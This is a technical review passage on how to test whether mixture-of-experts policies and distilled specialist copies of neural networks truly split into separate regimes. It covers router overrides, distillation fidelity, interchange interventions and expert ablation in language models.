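Even if a policy has specialists and a router, the specialists may all do the same thing, in which case the router's choices make no difference. Ly and colleagues tested this by overriding the router.

Their robot has five experts, one each for rough ground, stairs up, stairs down, gaps and hurdles. The router reads a small height map of the ground around the robot. During training, the true type of terrain determines which expert acts, and the router separately learns to predict that type. The researchers took finished policies, ran each in 256 simulated environments for 3,000 steps, and changed only how the experts were chosen:

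| Choice of expert | Router trained on terrain labels | Router trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| As trained (average return) | 129.1 | 120.2 |
| Only the router's first choice | +1.8% | −101% |
| A random expert at every step | −61.1% | −121% |
| An equal blend of all five | −34.0% | −5% |
| The expert for the true terrain | +0.4% | – |

A fall of more than 100% means that the return became negative.

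With the labelled router, using only its first choice does no harm, but using a random expert does severe harm. The experts must therefore differ, and the router must pick suitable ones. Three other policies with labelled routers showed the same pattern, with changes of +2% to +7% for the first choice and −55% to −60% for a random expert. The equal blend would have been a poor test by itself, because these experts never acted as a blend in training and might have failed for that reason alone.

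With the router trained without labels, by contrast, the first-choice expert acting alone does almost as badly as a random one, while an equal blend of all five does nearly as well as the trained router. The experts seem to depend on being added together, since if they were copies of one another, any of them could act alone without loss. For example, if the correct steering action is g, two specialists that output 2g and 0 average to g, but neither is useful alone. A list of five experts would suggest five regimes, although the policy works as one undivided function.

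Ly and colleagues tried three other routers without terrain labels: one with no balancing term, one that received the 64-number description of the terrain, and one that used a clustering method from an earlier walking robot. None learned to choose usefully between experts. The balancing term did little to prevent this because it is satisfied when each expert handles a fifth of the states, but also when each contributes a fifth of every action, which is close to what happened.

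These failures show that training a router only to increase reward may not push it towards a split that a person would consider obvious. They do not rule out regimes in the task, since the terrain was partly readable from the robot's own images and the labelled experts did come to differ.

Some of the 61% loss probably comes from constant switching between experts. The robot chooses actions 50 times a second, so picking a random expert each time means switching about 40 times a second, which no expert had experienced in training. Choosing one random expert for a whole episode would separate the effect of switching from the effect of choosing experts at random, but the researchers did not run that version.

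The same override works on specialists distilled from a finished network, though they sometimes pass it easily. The CartPole copy by Vasic and colleagues has one expert that pushes left and one that pushes right. It would certainly fail to balance the pole with a random router, and so pass the test, even though its split explains nothing about the teacher.

### A neat match that training guarantees

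The labelled router mostly uses one expert on each type of terrain. Ly and colleagues measured the most-used expert's share on each of the five types. That share averaged 0.90 for the labelled router and 0.21 for the unlabelled one, where the lowest possible value is 0.20.

The score of 0.90 doesn't show that the policy has five regimes. The researchers assigned each expert to a terrain before training and taught the router to name the terrain, which it does correctly 97.1% of the time. Any accurate classifier would produce such a match, even if all five experts had learned the same function. The score would also be a perfect 1 if every terrain went to a single expert. Only the random-routing test gives evidence that the experts differ.

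Finding distinct experts doesn't show that the task needs them either. The researchers trained seven versions on a course that became harder as the robot improved. Six ended between levels 5 and 8, and the version with a single expert reached the highest level of the six. The seventh had five experts and reached about level 20, but its critic also received the terrain label, so the experts may not be the reason it did better. Each training episode contained only one type of terrain, so the robot never had to switch partway through. After further training, the seventh version succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts on a longer course with several types of terrain in a row. A version without separate experts failed every time on the stairs and hurdles, but it also lacked an improved method for placing the feet, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts either.

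### When separate policies learn better than one

*Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung, 2026) builds the regimes into the task, so they don't have to be found. The rules or rewards change on a fixed schedule, and the agent always knows which phase it is in. The paper compares a single policy that receives the phase and a clock as inputs, a separate policy for each phase, and a network with shared layers and a separate output for each phase.

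The three designs can in principle represent the same behaviour. If πₘ is the specialist for phase m, a single policy can reproduce all the specialists by computing π(a | s, m) = πₘ(a | s). Any difference in reward must therefore come from how the policies learn. It also follows that a single network could contain any number of specialists that nobody built in.

Loussouarn and colleagues divide each phase into a transition, when the agent is still dealing with the situation it inherited, and a settled period. Separate policies do better in a phase when

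(1 − λ)G > λK,

where λ is the share of the phase taken up by the transition, G is the reward per step that specialists gain in the settled period, and K is what they lose per step in the transition. If G and K are equal, specialists win as soon as the transition takes up less than half the phase.

One test used two simulated high-altitude platforms that provide mobile coverage and must follow crowds of users as they move from one phase to the next, over 20 phases. Crossing the area takes up to 100 steps, so separate policies should start to outperform a single policy when phases last about 200 steps. At 100 steps per phase, the single policy earned a reward of 31.8 per step and the separate policies earned 20.9. At 200, the separate policies were slightly ahead. At 500, they earned 42.4, well above both the single policy and the other alternative.

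A pendulum task varied how different the phases were. It had ten phases, each with its own target angle, and a setting h that moved the targets from identical (0) to as far apart as possible (1). Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better:

| h | Single policy | Shared layers | Separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.37 | −2.79 | −6.01 |
| 0.25 | −2.19 | −2.59 | −5.11 |
| 0.5 | −3.98 | −3.84 | −3.98 |
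| 0.75 | −2.67 | −2.69 | −2.61 |
| 1 | −1.69 | −1.64 | −1.60 |

At h = 0 there is only one phase, and the separate policies do badly because each gets a tenth of the data. When the researchers gave these policies four times as much data, they matched the single policy. Ten specialists can therefore perform as well as one policy on a task that needs only one, so good performance by a set of specialists does not show that the task has that many regimes.

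Poor performance by a single policy is equally hard to interpret. On the platform task, the researchers distilled 20 specialists that scored 46.7 into one network. It scored only 13.0, and a larger network with more training reached 27.7. A single policy that matches the specialists must exist in principle, so the failure is at least partly due to training. One model's failure to copy a policy therefore doesn't show that the policy has separate parts.

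Separate policies can also fail when one phase affects the next. In a small grid world, reaching a goal worth 1 left the agent trapped behind a wall in the next phase, while reaching a goal worth 0.9 did not. The single policy chose the 0.9 goal in 96% of episodes, but the separate policies chose it in 10%, because each had learned to maximise reward only in its own phase.

The researchers trained all of these policies from scratch and supplied the phases themselves. The results help predict when specialists will be useful, but they do not show whether the single policy is internally divided into the same phases.

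### Phases that people recognise

The router in PA-MoE was trained without phase labels, so its agreement with people is more informative than the match between the labelled router and the terrain. Three people marked the phases in 50 episodes, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. Kappa corrects for chance. For example, if two people agree on 88% of steps and would agree on 30% by chance, kappa is (0.88 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.83. The router's phases matched the human labels on 87% of steps, and most disagreements were near phase boundaries.

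The high kappa shows that people largely agree on the phases in an episode, so the router was compared with a fairly consistent standard. The 87% isn't corrected for chance, so it isn't directly comparable with the kappa. The 87% also fits poorly with another result from *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, in which each expert handled between 64% and 82% of the actions in the phase that the researchers named after it. If both results measured how often the right expert acts, the overall share could not exceed 82%. The two analyses probably defined phases or overlap differently.

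The overlap suggests that the router tends to switch when a person would say the agent has started doing something else, such as handling an object after searching for it. This makes the experts easier to name. It doesn't establish that the policy itself works differently after a switch, since the router and the annotators may both be responding to obvious events in the text. Low agreement wouldn't prove that the phases were meaningless either, because a policy could be divided in a way that people don't expect.

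Other experiments with PA-MoE suggest that the exact timing of the switches matters only a little. The researchers compared these versions:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One small expert | 88.3% |
| One expert as large as the four together | 91.4% |
| Four experts, random switches at the same average rate | 90.6% |
| Four experts, a switch every five steps | 92.2% |
| Four experts, learned phases | 93.8% |

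Learned phases beat a fixed timetable by 1.6 percentage points, or about two of the 140 test tasks. The larger number of weights accounts for 3.1 of the 5.5 points gained over one small expert, and dividing the weights among four experts with a learned router accounts for the other 2.4. The division may still help on tasks with several phases, such as those that involve cooling something, where it raised success from 78.9% to 89.5%. It made no difference on picking up an object, which has a single phase.

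The researchers also take the fact that four experts performed best as a sign that ALFWorld has four modes of behaviour. Success was 91.7% with three experts, 93.8% with four and 91.2% with five, but each figure varied by about two points between training runs, so the peak at four is uncertain. Success fell to 85.9% with six experts, which the researchers attribute partly to each expert seeing too few examples. More experts might therefore work better with more training data, even though the household tasks would be the same.

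## Whether a copy that behaves alike computes alike

The two steering specialists and their router give the same action as the original network in every state, but they compute it differently. In the network, neurons p and n carry the goal's position to the output in every state, and neuron h adds a correction when the hazard is close. In the copy, one specialist approaches the goal, the other avoids the hazard, and only one of them acts at a time.

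Setting the output of one part to zero reveals the difference. The table shows the resulting action in two states with the goal at g = 0.5.

| Disabled part | Action at c = 0.2 | Action at c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Network: goal path | 0 | −1.6 |
| Network: hazard path | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Copy: approach specialist | 0 | −1.1 |
| Copy: avoidance specialist | 0.5 | 0 |

Disabling the goal path changes the action in both regimes, while disabling the approach specialist changes it in only one. Another network could store both rules and use c to choose between them, and disabling its parts would give the same results as for the copy. The two networks would steer identically, so nobody could tell from their actions which had a separate part for each regime.

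### How far students depart from their teachers

Many copies do not even match their teachers' outputs. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found this in image classifiers in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, even when the copy, or student, had the same architecture as the teacher and would have matched it exactly with the same weights. On handwritten digits, students agreed with their teachers on more than 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80% for students of a single 56-layer network, even after the researchers added many computer-generated images to the training data. Agreement was highest, at about 86%, when the teacher combined five networks.

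Often the students had not even learned to match their teachers on the training images. In a simpler experiment with a 20-layer network, agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000. A matching student existed, but training failed to find it from a distant start. When the researchers started students a quarter of the way from random weights to the teacher's final weights, the students still matched the teacher poorly, but those started 37.5% of the way reached nearly full agreement.

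Small control policies are often easier to copy. The CartPole copies, for example, reached more than 99% agreement. Neural specialists and routers can still get stuck in the same way, because researchers usually train them step by step from random weights. A linear specialist for a fixed regime avoids the problem because least squares finds the best fit directly.

Two models can also agree often when neither is a copy of the other. Suppose three independently trained classifiers classify 55%, 75% and 95% of images correctly. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of images, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. Stanton and colleagues therefore also measured how well a teacher agreed with students of a different teacher. These students often agreed with it nearly as well as its own student did.

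The same control would work for distilled policies. Almost any competent CartPole policy pushes the same way when the pole is tipping, so a copy's 99% agreement with its teacher is more informative if copies of another network agree with that teacher much less often.

Later studies differ on whether closer imitation makes a better student. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* reports that, on small datasets, agreement between student and teacher correlated strongly with the benefit of distillation, though agreement always fell short of 100%. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between agreement and performance. In *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026), agreement was about the same for four pairs of image networks, but only some of the students gained accuracy from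 distillation.

Students can also pick up their teachers' errors more readily than their correct answers. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), distillation from teachers trained on randomly altered images raised agreement on wrong answers by about 12% and agreement on right answers by far less. With ordinary teachers, agreement on wrong answers rose by about 0.2%. This would help someone who studies a copy to find the teacher's mistakes. But the LunarLander copies that outscored their teachers probably lost some of their teachers' mistakes, so researchers have to measure which errors a copy keeps.

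Most of this work compares outputs. In one experiment, Stanton and colleagues also compared the students' activations with the teacher's. Students that started from the teacher's initial weights had slightly more similar activations than students that started from other weights, but they agreed with the teacher no more often (77.1% versus 77.2%). The increase in similarity was smaller than the spread between runs, so this is only a hint that internal similarity and matching behaviour can vary separately.

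### Swapping activations between inputs

Ablation, or disabling part of a network, can show that the part matters without showing what it computes. An interchange intervention tests a claim about what the part computes. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its activations with those from another input, and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y and then adds z. Given (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. The researcher takes the activations that supposedly hold x + y from a run on (4, 5, 6), where x + y is 9, and inserts them into the run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. If those activations held only x, the output would become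 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

If such predictions hold for every pair of inputs and every intermediate value, the simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the two as having the same counterfactual behaviour, meaning they would still agree if an intermediate value had been different. It also gives an example of a trained network where inspecting the weights gives no clue whether it implements a given algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) applies the same test to values spread over many neurons.

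A researcher can decide between the two accounts of the steering network with an interchange intervention, running the network on the state (0.5, 0.2) while inserting activations from (0.5, 0.9). If the network had a router, some activation would encode which regime applies. Inserting that activation would switch on the avoidance rule, a = g − 4c + 2, while c remained 0.2, so the action would be 0.5 − 0.8 + 2 = 1.7. In this network, inserting p or n changes nothing, because the goal is in the same place in both states, and inserting h gives −1.1. No combination gives 1.7, so the hidden neurons contain no such switch.

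The inserted values also come from the network's normal operation, whereas Soligo and colleagues disabled modules by setting their weights to −50, which could push the network into states it never otherwise enters. A swap can still create an unusual combination, because the inserted value may never normally occur alongside the others.

Geiger and colleagues contrast their method with probes and attribution. A probe can detect information in a network's activations even if the network never uses it. An attribution method gives each part a single number, which does not show what the part computes or what it combines with.

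A larger test used sentence pairs, where a network must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. A network based on the pretrained language model BERT reached 88.5% accuracy and partly followed the structure of the logical procedure that produced the correct answers. An LSTM, an older type of network, showed no such structure, but its accuracy was only 46.3%. The comparison shows that the method can give a negative result, but it would be more relevant to copies if both networks had performed equally well.

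The method also depends on how freely researchers may match activations to variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak conditions, any network matches any algorithm perfectly if the function that translates between them can be arbitrarily complex. With non-linear translations, even networks with random weights passed more than 80% of interchange tests, because the translation was doing the computation that researchers would have credited to the network. Allowing only linear translations prevents this but could miss information that the network stores in a non-linear form. A sensible precaution is to repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network, much as Adebayo and colleagues did for saliency maps.

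Interchange interventions can also be part of training. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes how to train a network until swapping its activations has the effects a chosen causal model predicts. *CAuSE* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary distillation, which only teaches a student to reproduce outputs. A researcher could train specialists so that swapping their intermediate values has the same effect as swapping activations in the teacher. *CAuSE* describes the resulting correspondence as guaranteed, but training may leave some mismatches, so the copy would still need testing on swaps not used in training.

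A researcher who cannot access the activations can still rule out some copies by changing the inputs. Suppose that in the recorded trips, the goal was straight ahead (g = 0) whenever the hazard was close. An avoidance specialist that computes 2 − 4c would then match every recording. But if the researcher moves the goal to g = 0.5 with the hazard at c = 0.9, the specialist outputs −1.6 and the network outputs −1.1, which shows that the specialist is wrong.

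### A test for decomposed policies

No published study appears to have carried out all of these tests on specialists distilled from a policy. A researcher could combine them as follows:

1. Use one set of episodes to define the regimes and distil the specialists and router.
2. For each specialist, search the original network for neurons, or linear combinations of neurons, that match it under interchange interventions.
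3. Before disabling anything, write down how the action should change in each regime and what result would count against the decomposition.
4. Record states from new episodes, disable each matched part and measure how the network's action changes in every regime.
5. Repeat the measurement with random parts of the same size from the same layers.
6. Let the altered network act in the task and measure its return.

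The altered network should be tested on recorded states first, because if it chooses the actions, it can drift into unfamiliar states, where its errors may have nothing to do with the disabled part.

The results also need a pass criterion, and *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) sets one for language models that would work for policies too. A part passes if its effect on its own regime exceeds the average effect of the random parts by at least two standard deviations, and its largest effect on any other regime is at most a third of the effect on its own.

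In the steering network, the goal path is the closest match for the approach specialist. The match fails because disabling the path changes the action by 0.5 in both test states, so it affects the avoidance regime as much as the approach regime. The hazard path is a better match for the avoidance specialist, since disabling it changes the action by 1.6 at c = 0.9 and not at all at c = 0.2.

However, the avoidance specialist supplies the whole action in its regime, so disabling its counterpart in the network should leave an action of 0, but the network's action is 0.5. The hazard path is a real module that works in only one regime, but it does not compute what the specialist computes. Step 3 requires a prediction of the action itself because a test of selectivity alone would miss this difference.

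Small policies make the comparison with random parts easier. In a layer of six neurons, like those Alikhasi and Lelis used, a part with two neurons has 14 alternatives of the same size, so a researcher can test them all. In a layer of 64 neurons, a part with eight has more than four billion, so the researcher has to sample them.

### The experts in Command A+

Salomone and colleagues tested Command A+, Cohere's 218-billion-parameter language model. Its layers contain 128 experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The researchers recorded which experts the router favoured for Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general questions, and chose a family of 16 for each. They registered these families before disabling any. They disabled a family by preventing the router from selecting its experts, so it selected others instead.

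They then measured, in nats, how much worse the model became at predicting each kind of text. An increase of 1.80 nats means that the model gives the correct token about a sixth of its previous probability on average. The last column compares each language with the other languages and each skill with the other skills.

| Family | Effect on its own kind of text | Effect required to beat random experts | Largest effect on another kind |
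|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | – |

Arabic, Spanish and mathematics pass the registered test. Spanish passes by 0.002 and code fails by 0.009, so tiny changes could alter how many pass. Only Arabic passes under a stricter rule that allows for measurement uncertainty. Running the model at full numerical precision gave the same result for Arabic, but Spanish narrowly failed even the registered test.

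How separate the experts looked also depended on the measure. Spanish looked separate on one collection of texts, but on Wikipedia articles, disabling its experts also harmed performance on Arabic. Disabling the mathematics experts reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics problems and by 11 on general questions, which suggests that the two share experts. However, the mathematics test had only 25 problems, so the 16-point drop amounts to four answers.

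Salomone and colleagues conclude that apparent modularity mostly disappears under careful testing. This fairly describes the strict result, but five of the six families did affect their own kind of text more than random experts did, even though they were not separate enough to count as modules. The researchers also checked their method on Qwen3, a model in which others had reported clear families. The result they give concerns which experts the router picks, so it does not establish that the ablation test would detect several modules where they exist.

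In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) reach a more favourable view of experts in other language models. They used a language model to describe what each expert does, and a second model could usually tell from the description which texts activated the expert. They then wrote new sentences to test some of the descriptions. For example, a sentence for an expert that helps to complete fixed phrases might contain "the elephant in the", and the expert should make "room" more likely. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time.

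These results rest on attribution, and nobody disabled the experts to test whether the model would still work without them. They are still compatible with the findings on Command A+. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts do narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in mathematical notation, rather than specialize in broad subjects. A family of 16 experts chosen for mathematics could then do many such jobs, some of which are also necessary for answering general questions.

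The procedure carries over to control policies better than the count of one module in six does. Command A+ comes with labelled experts, whereas a researcher has to search an ordinary policy network for its parts, which makes chance matches more likely. Different starting states or versions of the task take the place of different texts, and errors in the action and losses in return take the place of different measures. Disabling a part might change the action everywhere but reduce the return in only one regime, because small errors are harmless in the others. The part would then look selective if the researcher measured only the return.

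### When assigned roles overlap

Experts assigned different roles may still do similar work. Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, studied classifiers that combine different kinds of data, such as images and text. Some experts were each assigned to use one kind of data, one to use the information that several kinds share, and one to use information that emerges only from their combination. The experts could still develop similar internal representations because they received the same encoded inputs and trained on the same task.

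The researchers added a penalty on this similarity and checked whether attribution maps became more accurate. They masked the highest-scoring features and measured how much more the classifier's output for its chosen answer fell than when they masked random features. The table shows this difference for an app-screen classification task, and higher values are better.

| Training | Difference from random masking |
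|---|---|
| Neither roles nor penalty | 16.5 |
| Roles only | 13.2 |
| Penalty only | 17.5 |
| Roles and penalty | 29.1 |

Combining roles with the penalty gave the best result, while roles alone did not help. The combined result is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 11.4 over three training runs, but the penalty also improved the maps on two other datasets.

In a test with artificial data, Kim and colleagues knew which of four experts should handle each case. Without the penalty, the router gave the right expert between 16% and 31% of the weight. An even split would give it 25%, so the roles had little influence on the routing. The penalty raised these shares to between 27% and 42%, so most of the weight still went to experts with other roles.

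This study is weaker evidence about internal structure than the one on Command A+, because it masked inputs rather than disabling experts. It is more relevant to how researchers build a copy. If a copy has neural specialists with a soft router, the specialists' names may mean little unless someone checks how much the specialists overlap. Linear specialists are easier to check because researchers can compare their coefficients directly, as Deproost and colleagues do when merging cells.

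### Parts that only work together

Testing parts one at a time can miss effects that depend on several of them. In *CO-GRAFT*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) measured such interactions in language models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They paired each agent trained by reinforcement learning with the same model before that training, and had the two produce each answer together. They divided the work into four jobs: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and giving the final answer. They tried all 16 ways of assigning these jobs to the two models and measured the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

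For a model from the Llama family with 3 billion parameters, reinforcement learning improved the score by 31.6 percentage points on one set of questions. Giving only the reasoning to the trained agent added 0.1 points, and giving it only the decisions lost 2.5. Giving it both added 6.4. The interaction is the joint effect minus the separate effects:

6.4 − (0.1 − 2.5) = 8.8

Someone who tested the two jobs separately would have concluded that training had hardly improved either. Chandradevan and colleagues also calculated Shapley values for the four jobs and found that writing better queries accounted for little of the improvement. The paper puts its share at no more than 15%, although a few of the paper's results reach 16%.

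In one agent, giving the final answer accounted for 38% of the improvement, but this share fell to −5% under more lenient scoring, so the agent had mainly learned the required format. In another check, a fixed number of searches worked about as well as letting the trained agent decide when to stop. The agent had apparently learned how many searches the task usually needs, but not when a particular question needs another.

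CO-GRAFT exchanges pieces of text between models without changing their internal parts. For a control policy, the closest equivalent would be to let the original act in some regimes and the specialists in others. With two regimes, four sets of episodes would cover every combination. If a copy outscored its teacher, comparing these sets would show where the improvement came from and whether it depended on changes in both regimes. But like any comparison of behaviour, it would not show how the original computes its actions.

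The arithmetic is also useful inside the network. In one type of spiking network studied by Ramavarapu and colleagues, cutting the output of one latent module changed the return by −77 points and cutting the other changed it by −117, but cutting both changed it by only −3. The interaction is −3 − (−77 − 117) = 191 points, which is larger than the effect of cutting either module alone. The opposite can happen when two neurons compute the same value and the network uses the larger one. Disabling either neuron then changes nothing, while disabling both removes the value completely. Each additional module doubles the number of combinations to test, so this approach suits policies with only a few candidate modules.

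### When only the copy will be used

An engineer who only wants a usable copy can object that all these tests examine the wrong thing. If the copy controlled the vehicle, the engineer could edit the avoidance specialist to make the vehicle swerve less and predict the new action exactly, without finding a matching part in the original network.

The objection is sound if the copy completely replaces the original, the engineer tests the copy under the conditions in which it will operate, and the copy's parts do separate work. The parts are guaranteed to do separate work when the router picks one linear specialist at a time, but not when several experts blend their actions. For example, in the robot whose router was trained without terrain labels, the experts failed to work alone.

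The objection fails when the original remains in use. An auditor who relied on the copy to explain the original might disable the goal path in the steering network, expecting the vehicle to stop approaching its goal but avoid hazards as before. At c = 0.9, the action would change from −1.1 to −1.6, so the vehicle would also swerve harder. Stanton and colleagues make a related point about outputs, arguing that close agreement with the teacher is crucial when people use a student to interpret it or expect the student to inherit qualities such as robustness.

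The objection can also fail when conditions change after the copy takes over. The taxi-driving clones that Gross and colleagues studied were identical on the original task of five jobs, so any of them could have replaced another. With eight jobs, the best of the five clones succeeded with a probability of 0.23, and with nine jobs all of them failed, although a policy exists that can complete ten. A policy that followed the majority vote of the five always completed seven jobs but never eight, so on eight jobs it did worse than the best single clone.

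Checking the clones on eight jobs before using them would have revealed these failures, so the engineer does not have to reconstruct the teacher's mechanism. But the engineer cannot rely on the original's record in conditions where nobody has tested the copy. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* argues that developers should account for the losses that matter for a student's intended use. For a replacement policy, this would include any test that the original passed and the copy failed, and any that nobody has yet repeated on the copy.
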